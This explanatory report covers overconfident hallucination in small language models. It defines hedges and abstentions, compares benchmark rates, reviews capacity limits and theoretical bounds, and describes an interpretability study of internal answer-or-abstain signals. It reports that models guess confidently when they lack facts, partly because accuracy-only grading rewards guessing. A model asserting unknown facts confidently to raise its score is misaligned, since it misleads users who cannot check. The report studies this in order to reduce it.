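# Overconfident hallucination in small language models on specialised domains

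## What counts as a false assertion, a hedge or an abstention

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucination. Models of every size do this, but small models, the kind that fit on a laptop or a phone, hold fewer facts and are wrong most often on questions that need specialised knowledge. They also differ greatly in how they respond when they lack a fact. Some decline to answer, some answer with a caution, and some answer everything in the same tone. Measuring that difference requires a few terms that everyday speech does not distinguish.

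Suppose that cooks in one mountain valley make a dumpling filled with nettles, and that only a handful of web pages mention it. Someone asks a model what goes into the filling. It might reply in any of these ways:

- "Nettles."
- "Spinach."
- "I think it might be spinach."
- "I don't know."

"I don't know" is an abstention because the model declines to give an answer. Every other response on the list is an assertion because it commits to a specific claim. A hedge such as "I think it might be" marks an answer as uncertain, but the answer is still an assertion.

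Both spinach replies are hallucinations if the word means a plausible false statement of fact, here one that comes from the model's own memory, without documents or search. Usage varies. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", which might exclude the hedged reply, and a few lines later as "plausible but false statements", which would include it. The broader sense is easier to grade because a grader can check a filling against a recipe without judging how confident a sentence sounds.

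Papers also differ on what counts as a hedge, so anyone counting hedges has to decide beforehand which expressions to include. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes stronger expressions too. Its prompt for extracting hedges lists "almost certain" and "highly likely" beside "probably" and "think". By that list, "it is almost certainly spinach" is a hedge, though most people would hear it as an assurance.

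Some replies fall between an assertion and an abstention. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives grading rules for these, which apply to the dumpling example with little trouble. "Nettles, or spinach, or chard, I'm not sure which" includes the right filling but counts as no attempt because it never settles on one. "Most people would say nettles, but I'd have to check" counts as right. "I don't know exactly, but it's some kind of meat" counts as wrong because it contradicts the true answer, even though it opens like an abstention.

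The nettle filling is a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in training text. A tester can also ask about an invented dumpling. If the model describes the filling anyway, it has accepted the false premise. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions about invented things that a model answers as if the things existed.

### Small models and the people who rely on them

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. Size is usually measured in parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a phone app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT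 Data Processing* (2026) cites published upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) allows up to 12 billion and occasionally 20 billion.

This report treats a model as small if it has up to about 14 billion parameters, a higher limit than most of these definitions set. If a developer does not publish sizes, the report uses its smallest tier instead (the models sold as mini, nano or Haiku). A model family is a set of models from one developer and generation that share a design and training recipe, such as Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1.

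People run small models for fairly practical reasons. *HARISSA* (2026) compares a local model, which has no per-token price, with a frontier model priced at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The local model also works offline and uses less energy per query. *lm-Meter* (2025) stresses privacy, especially for patient records and financial data, which can stay on the device. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that their motives included privacy, reliability and avoiding providers' content restrictions. The mini and nano tiers mostly run on the developer's servers, so the reasons to use them are price and speed.

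Many users of small models did not choose to use one. *As We May Search* (2026) notes that Chrome ships with Google's Gemini Nano and that Apple Intelligence runs models on the device. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT sent users' remaining queries to a mini version once they reached a usage limit.

A cook from the valley would know that "spinach" is wrong, but someone who asks because they don't know has little to judge the answer by except its tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports from earlier experiments that people rely on answers with no marker of confidence even more than on emphatic ones ("it's definitely..."), and rely less on hedged ones. An unhedged "Spinach" therefore does more damage than "I think it might be spinach", though a grader marks both wrong.

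A user who picked a small model because it works offline cannot look up the answer. Users who can check may still miss a false answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

### The rates, worked on two of OpenAI's small models

Let C be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions, so the number of questions is N = C + W + A. Let H be the number of assertions, right or wrong, that are hedged. The table applies the formulas to the four dumpling replies, as if one model had given them all, and to two real models.

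| Rate | Formula | Dumpling replies | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| Abstention rate | A / N | 25% | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate | W / N | 50% | 26% | 75% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | W / (N − C) | 67% | 33% | 99% |
| Hedging rate | H / (C + W) | 33% | no count | no count |

The accuracy, abstention and error figures for the two models come from OpenAI's blog post, and the conditional rates are calculated from them as 26 / 78 and 75 / 76. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The system card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini.

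The figures come from tests on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, a paid trainer wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

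The trainers also saw four answers from OpenAI's models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Because this rule favours questions that models get wrong, o4-mini's 75% error rate in the table does not estimate how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

A language model grades each reply as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) states that a reply which contradicts the reference answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". The hedged spinach answer would therefore get the same grade as the plain one, which is why the bottom row of the table has no entry for the real models. To fill that row, a tester has to mark hedges separately, and should do so for right answers as well as wrong ones.

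In the table, o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the other results make accuracy alone look like a poor way to choose a model. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, o4-mini abstains on about one in 76, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on two out of three. Any scoring rule that deducts a mark for a wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

OpenAI has an interest in a comparison that flatters its newer model, so a rival's measurement is worth having. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, ran both models on SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned subset of 1,000 questions. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4% of them and got 17.3% right; o4-mini attempted 96.5% and got 23.0% right. The conditional rates work out at about 28% and 95%, so the contrast holds up. The price of caution looks higher there, though, nearly six points of accuracy where OpenAI's table has two.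 (Their results table heads the share of questions not attempted "Hedged". In the terms above that is the abstention rate.)

Published benchmarks use "hallucination rate" for different fractions. In the GPT-5 system card, it is the plain error rate on SimpleQA, 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, uses it for the conditional rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get fully right. Partly right answers therefore count only in the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, also counts only the questions a model did not get right. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates one of its two hallucination rates over only the replies that were not abstentions.

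On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to 26% of all questions, 33% of the questions it did not answer correctly (including abstentions), and 54% of the questions it attempted. For o4-mini, the figures are 75%, 99% and 76%. A "hallucination rate" is therefore nearly useless for comparing two models unless its denominator is stated.

The conditional rate covers only what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and it can rank models in the opposite order from accuracy. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest tier, got 16% of the questions right and had a conditional rate of 26%. The much larger GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right and had a conditional rate of 81%.

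The conditional rate also has a weakness, because a model can lower it by abstaining at random. If a random filter let through only 48% of o4-mini's replies, the share that gpt-5-thinking-mini attempts, o4-mini's conditional rate would fall from 99% to about 41% with no gain in judgement. The filter would show up in its accuracy, which would drop from 24% to about 12%, while the share of attempted answers that were right would stay at 24%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that share is 46%, so its abstentions seem to fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong, although a comparison between two separately trained models cannot prove this.

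### Hedging, abstention and calibration are different things

A reply is a hedge because of its wording, and an abstention if it gives no answer. Calibration can only be judged over many replies, because it is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If the model says "Spinach, 80% sure", it has given a verbalised confidence, which is a probability or confidence level stated on request. To check the 80%, a tester has to collect all the answers given with that figure and see whether four in five are right. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated confidence and the share that are right.

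A related measure, AUROC, depends only on ranking. It is the probability that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with 0.5 as chance. A model that assigned 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but it would be badly calibrated if it got only a quarter of the answers right.

Two models can abstain at nearly the same rate and still differ in calibration, so counting abstentions doesn't measure calibration. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o left 1.0% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%. When Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy than GPT-4o-mini's was, though both were overconfident.

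A model can also produce hedges that carry no information. Rathi and colleagues gave models example answers worded with certainty or doubt, to get them to word their own multiple-choice answers the same way. Llama 3.1 8B did so, but its accuracy was about the same whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Across five languages, 49% of its most strongly worded answers were wrong. Because the prompt called for this wording, the experiment does not show how often the model hedges unasked.

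Hedges like that may not help the person reading them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people judged an AI partner's replies in a puzzle task. Hedged messages made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the experimenters placed the hedges using the true outcome. The same benefit did not appear when they placed about as many hedges using a measure of the model's own uncertainty. A puzzle task differs from a question about a recipe, but badly placed hedges are unlikely to work better on facts.

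According to OpenAI's blog post, none of this requires a large model. A small model with no Māori can abstain when asked a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement, and the dumpling question looks harder. A small model's training data may include the valley's recipe once or never, but it includes many other dumplings, a good number of them filled with spinach.

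## Why small models lack specialist facts and guess anyway

When a small model answers that the nettle dumpling contains spinach, it lacks the fact and fails to decline. These problems have different causes. A model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, and largely determines whether the assistant answers or abstains when it lacks a fact.

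### How many facts a small model can hold

A few facts recur across the web, but most appear rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose or distort the rare ones.

By 2023, Kandpal and colleagues had found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Within the BLOOM family, size explained 98% of the variation. Mallen and colleagues had also confirmed that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up the answer worked where the model's memory failed.

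Li's own test put 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Many of the questions were about the founding years of institutions or the work of little-cited computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. On the third level, scores ranged from near zero for models under 1 billion parameters to 97% for the largest.

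Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge per parameter had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter reportedly has. Next year's 4-billion-parameter models will probably still lack the specialist facts that current models of that size lack.

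Li attributes small models' lack of specialist facts to limited storage. A model can work out a sum, but it has to memorise the year a museum opened. Even if it can guess the era, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Published estimates put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so at the low end a 4-billion-parameter model has room for about a gigabyte. The model also needs those parameters for grammar and reasoning.

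The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its design makes scores depend somewhat on model size. Li sorted the questions into levels by which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining, so refusals can look like missing knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1%, seven points below the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Li thinks drops like this reflect more refusals rather than lost knowledge.

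A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish missing facts from stored facts that a model fails to produce. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model then supplied it in more than half of its tries. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions were reversed, such as "Who played their first gig at this club?" instead of "Where did this band play its first gig?"

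The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lacked 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model lacked 23%. As size grew, a larger share of the errors involved facts that the model had stored but could not recall. For the strongest models, the long-tail problem is now mostly one of recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

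Small models still lack some facts entirely, which limits how much reasoning can help them. In the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. The tested facts came from Wikipedia, which is a fairly easy source, so a recipe that appears on a handful of pages is probably missing more often than these figures suggest.

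If storage is the constraint, extra storage should help most with rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave small models a large bank of additional parameters and had them fetch a small block suited to each prompt. Performance improved most on long-tail data.

Fluency depends much less on size than factual recall does. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) splits a set of models at the median size and reports that the larger half did 39.5% better on facts from memory but only 18.3% better on linguistic competence. Linguistic competence levelled off at around 5 to 7 billion parameters. A small model can therefore be almost as fluent as a large one even when its answer is wrong.

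### Facts that appear only once in training

Even with unlimited storage, a base model would still make some errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove this for certain facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Suppose a model's training data contains a million statements about where dishes come from, and a fifth of them concern a dish that appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, roughly a fifth of the next statements drawn from the same source will be about new dishes. A base model learns to produce text that resembles real text, so about a fifth of its own statements should also go beyond its training data. The training data doesn't include the origins of those dishes, and nearly all the places the model could name are wrong.

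A model could avoid hallucinating by repeating only statements from its training text, but it would then produce them more often than they occur in real text, which would make it miscalibrated. A model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with the same probability on average.

The simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text:

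hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents and M is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the documents are independent samples. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't infer one from the others, that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

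For the dishes, suppose n is 1,000,000 and 200,000 of the statements concern a dish that appears once, so M is 20%. If each dish comes from one of 100,000 villages, each fact has 99,999 false alternatives, and the third term is 0.3 points. The last term is 7 ÷ 1,000, or 0.7 points. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a false origin in at least 19% of its statements about dishes.

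Real dishes don't meet the conditions exactly. Once a text gives a dish's village, every other village is ruled out for that dish, so the missing statements are not all equally likely. Kalai and Vempala have a looser version of the bound for such cases. If the training text left out half of all dishes, the third term would double to 0.6 points, which hardly matters compared with the effect of patterns. A dish with a Georgian name probably comes from Georgia, so a model can often infer the country without having read it. The bound is therefore of little use for questions about a dish's country, but the village is closer to an arbitrary fact.

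Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the result in the research paper behind OpenAI's blog post. Their version also covers questions, such as "Where does this dish come from?", and training text in which some answers are "I don't know", but its guarantee is weaker. For the same million statements, the minimum error rate it guarantees is only about 8%, and for 100,000 statements it guarantees no minimum. The model might still make just as many errors, but this theorem doesn't prove that it will.

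These formulas don't include the number of parameters. A large and a small model trained on the same text have the same minimum, so the theorem doesn't explain why small models do worse. Their additional errors must come largely from facts that the training text repeated and the model did not retain. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about academic references, most of which appear online several times. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent such references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

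The bound also applies only to base models, because post-training can trade calibration for fewer false statements. The OpenAI paper gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly.

### Why guessing scores better

Many models still guess even though post-training can teach them to abstain. OpenAI's paper attributes much of this guessing to grading. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If "spinach" has a 10% chance of being right, answering earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so the best strategy for maximizing the score is never to abstain.

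The paper finds that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

Guessing raises a model's accuracy score more when the model knows less. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that knows 200 answers and guesses the rest with a 5% chance of success gets 40 more right, which raises its score from 20% to 24%, but also gives 760 false answers. A model that knows 800 answers and guesses the rest at the same success rate gains only one percentage point and gives 190 false answers. A developer who compares models by accuracy alone therefore has more reason to choose one that always answers when the models are small.

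This shows what the incentive is, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI replaced o4-mini with the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though the newer model was slightly less accurate. Other parts of training could also produce guessing, and researchers have tested one of them directly.

### Training on answers that the model does not know

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If those answers contain facts that the base model lacks, fine-tuning trains the model to make specific claims that its knowledge doesn't support.

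Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the base model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and marked a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

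The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at questions about other facts. When it was trained on unknown facts alone, its test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped early and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on the facts that the base model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. Unknown facts did little harm when training stopped early, because the model had hardly begun to learn them.

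PaLM 2-S answered every test question, so whenever it stopped getting a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead. This part of the study therefore can't show whether training on unknown facts makes a model abstain less. A further test showed that the model can be taught to abstain. The researchers used a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Based on their figures, wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The model abstained on about 41%.

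Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, address the question more directly with a small model, Qwen 3 4B. They split each example answer into single claims, wrote five questions about each claim, and counted a claim as known if the base model recovered it consistently. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same data, in which all, half or none of the retained factual claims were known. Each version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. After fine-tuning, they asked the models for biographies of 500 people.

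| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, of 500 | Claims supported by evidence in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data contained the same number of refusals each time, yet the model nearly stopped refusing once half of the claims around them were unknown to it. On a second test of 500 subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, refusals fell less steeply, from 97 to 45 and then to 22.

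The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers in the three versions differed somewhat in how many claims they contained. It is still the best evidence here that fine-tuning can teach a small model to assert things it hasn't learned. The cautious version's biographies also contained fewer supported claims, 2,679 in total against 4,268 for the version trained on half-known answers.

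Another possible explanation is that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan after learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. This did not happen when the invented place had a code for a name. Such interference might account for much of the accuracy that PaLM 2-S lost. Gekhman and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned to answer without grounds, because the damage spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set. Neither study settles which explanation is right, but interference alone would not obviously explain why Qwen 3 4B stopped declining to answer.

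Some developers already act on these findings. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the base model had learned in pretraining.

### Learning from a larger model

Many small models learn partly from the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. The simplest form fine-tunes the small model (the student) on answers from the large one (the teacher). If the teacher knew the valley's dumpling, it would supply "nettles", and a student without that fact would be trained to give an answer it doesn't know, which Becker and colleagues warn against. This is an inference from their result, since their training answers came from a crowd-sourced collection, not a larger model.

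Direct evidence on distillation is thinner and mixed. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that student models answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. It reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, had made the teacher models overconfident. The students, it reports, picked up this overconfidence and turned uncertainty into false statements. The analysis covers only cases where distillation failed, so it can't show how common the problem is.

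A teacher model can also be a poor guide on questions where it is uncertain. In *Distilling What Matters* (2026), distilling a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student brought a median gain of 4% where the teacher was accurate and 0.5% where it was uncertain. Before distillation, the student was often less uncertain than its teacher in those cases, and matching the teacher could overwrite knowledge that was already correct.

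*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) reports better results. It trained student models with 350 million to 1 billion parameters on the outputs of a Llama 2 teacher, and most improved on tests of hallucination, with one slight drop. But the scores are based on how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so they don't measure whether a student learned to decline to answer. Repeating Becker and colleagues' experiment with a larger model's answers as the training data would be more informative.

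### Whether small models must hallucinate more

OpenAI argues in a blog post that small models don't have to hallucinate more just because they know less. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language. OpenAI also says that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but the example is a favourable one because the language of the question reveals the gap in the model's knowledge. A question about a dumpling in plain English contains no such clue. The Gemma 3 results suggest how the difficulty changes with the amount a model knows. The smallest version lacked 85% of the Wikipedia facts, so declining every question would have been nearly the right policy for it, though it would have made the model useless. A model that holds half the facts in a subject has to judge whether it knows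 the answer to each question.

Small models can do some of this sorting. Becker and colleagues' main method removes unknown claims from the training answers and substitutes a refusal if too little remains. Qwen 3 4B trained this way declined 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection. Nearly all the additional refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had made false claims. On questions about invented concepts, the false acceptance rate fell from about 56% to 34%. The model also declined more questions that had real answers.

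Later stages of training can have a similar effect. The open model OLMo 3 7B declined to write 9 of the biographies after supervised fine-tuning and 229 after two further stages. Its number of parameters stayed the same, so size cannot explain the change.

A small model can match a larger one's error rate on specialist questions only by leaving many more of them unanswered, and it has to choose the ones it would otherwise get wrong. To do that, it needs an internal signal that differs between facts it has stored and answers it is making up.

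## Signs of not knowing inside small models

When a small model is about to give a made-up answer, such as "spinach", its internal activity may already differ from its activity on a question it can answer. If so, a developer could train the model to abstain when that difference appears, or build a monitor to detect it.

Anyone with a model's weights can look for such a difference. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to a running list of numbers. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, bring in information from earlier words. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the numbers at each word separately, and earlier research links them to recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits, scores for every token it could write next.

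### The margin before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used logits to study ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of five families. They picked out 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unknown", "Unfortunately" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). All other tokens count as opening an answer. They then read the logits at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and calculated a margin:

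margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

Suppose that after the dumpling question "Spinach" scores 14 and "I" scores 11. The margin is +3, so the model leans towards answering. A negative margin would mean it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases, and most of the exceptions began like an answer and then reversed.

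A reply that starts with "I" can also be a hedged assertion, such as "I think it might be spinach". The close match suggests that such replies were rare on these questions, but the margin could be misleading for a model that hedges a lot.

The questions came from three collections, each with answerable and unanswerable ones. KUQ's unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems, and the model can rely only on its memory. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions come with a passage that doesn't support an answer. In MuSiQue, they need several documents, one of which is missing.

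The margin separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.811. All 30 combinations of model and collection were above chance (0.5), though the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 was only 0.640. However, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The table gives averages over the three collections and also shows KUQ separately because it is the only one that tests memory.

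| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | The same, KUQ only | Answerable questions declined | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 34% | 45% | 27% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 19% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 53% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 16% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 36% | 39% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 35% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24% | 37% | 29% | 0.82 |
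| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 34% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 32% | 20% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16% | 21% | 37% | 0.86 |

Qwen 3.5 9B answered the smallest share of unanswerable questions (first column), but it declined 45% of the questions it could have answered, so much of its apparent judgement is general caution. Gemma 3 12B answered more than twice as many unanswerable questions, but its margin separates the two kinds of question better. It is also the only larger model that made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller model in its family.

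Ministral 3 14B answered more unanswerable questions than the 3B version (36% against 24%). Its AUROC is higher, though, so it seems to have a better internal signal but a stronger tendency to answer. A cut-off stricter than zero would make it decline more often. The two models are nearly level on KUQ alone, and the 14B model's extra errors come from the collections that supply documents. There is therefore no reason to expect it to do worse in tests where models answer from memory.

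These rates count answers to questions labelled unanswerable, and some of those answers are not false. One question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said that data sharing and patient engagement can, which seems a reasonable reply to an open research question. Another question asks which party's key figures mostly returned to parliament, after a passage stating that many of Labour's did not. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the question's premise fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues present both replies as failures to abstain. The 27% is therefore not a rate of false statements, and it is unknown how many of the answers a careful grader would excuse.

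### Which parts of the model set the margin

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a gate to individual attention heads and MLP layers. A gate works like a dimmer switch and scales a part's output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The model's own weights stayed fixed while the researchers adjusted the gates in three rounds:

1. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
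2. Starting from the result, they tuned again with an added pressure to open every gate.
3. Starting from the same result, they tuned again with an added pressure to close every gate.

If a part makes no difference to the task, its gate follows the pressure. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the closing pressure were labelled "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed shut despite the opening pressure were labelled "abstention-promoting". Together they form the Commit-Abstain Circuit of the paper's title, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP layers.

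The paper attributes the unwanted answers to timing. Through about the first 80% of the layers, contributions to the margin build up in favour of answering, whether or not the model eventually answers. When a model correctly declines an unanswerable question, the last layers then lower the margin sharply. When it answers one, the margin keeps rising through about 90% of the layers, and the later drop is too small to change the outcome. Commitment-promoting parts also tend to appear in earlier layers than abstention-promoting ones. In the average model, they outnumber abstention-promoting parts by about 2.5 to 1 over the first 70% of the depth, and the totals become about equal only at the end.

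The names of the two groups suggest more than the gating can establish. The procedure sorts parts by whether they push harder towards answering on answerable questions or on unanswerable ones. A part that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes strongly towards abstaining on unanswerable ones would therefore count as "commitment-promoting", since its gate would stay open because it helps to separate the two kinds of question. Conversely, an appendix to the paper describes a part that is labelled "abstention-promoting" even though it pushes towards answering on all questions, because it pushes harder on unanswerable ones.

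This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts produced more answers, when it should have produced more abstentions if those parts simply pushed towards answering. After the removal, 31.7% of all test questions flipped from abstaining to answering, only 3.4% flipped the other way, and the mean AUROC fell by 0.17. These parts seem to include much of the mechanism that distinguishes the two kinds of question. Removing the abstention-promoting parts also produced more answers on balance, but it lowered AUROC by only 0.03.

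The results of amplifying the parts fit their names better. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting parts cut the share of unanswerable test questions that models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable ones they declined from 32% to 42%. Multiplying the output by 1,000 worked less well, and models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions. So these parts do push models towards abstaining, but with little regard for whether a question is answerable. There is good evidence that a small set of parts shapes the decision, and the build-up across layers doesn't depend on the names. The division into early parts that commit and late parts that correct seems too simple.

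### Reading the parts separately

The margin is the sum of every part's contribution, so it loses some information about the individual parts. For the multiple sclerosis question, a single MLP layer in Llama 3.2 3B contributed +8.3 towards answering and outweighed many smaller contributions against it.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small separate network that takes each of the circuit's contributions as a separate input and predicts whether the model should answer. They used half of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The network was correct in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. With an equal number of parts from outside the circuit as input, it was correct in only about 69% of cases, so its accuracy depends on which parts it uses.

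Most of the gain under this policy came from models declining fewer answerable questions, 12.7% instead of 32%. The share of unanswerable questions they answered fell only from about 30% to 25% on average, and the change varied widely between collections. Calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures, the share fell from about 35% to 8% on KUQ, hardly changed on SQuAD 2.0 (42% to 39%), and rose from about 12% to 26% on MuSiQue.

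The KUQ result looks encouraging for questions answered from memory. Some of it probably comes from the form of the questions, because the wording often reveals that a question is about the future or an unsolved problem, and the network had trained on KUQ's own examples. On SelfAware, another collection that tests memory, the network decided correctly about 76% of the time without retraining, against 67% for the sign of the margin. That improvement is useful, but the network's accuracy was well below the 92% it reached on KUQ.

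### When the answer exists but the model never learned it

A question about the nettle dumpling differs from all of these because it has a definite answer, doesn't rely on a passage with a missing sentence, and isn't worded in a way that suggests missing information. A model might have a reliable internal signal for questions about the next century but none for questions about a recipe that was not in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and they list this among their limitations. Applying their results to specialist facts is an inference that needs its own test.

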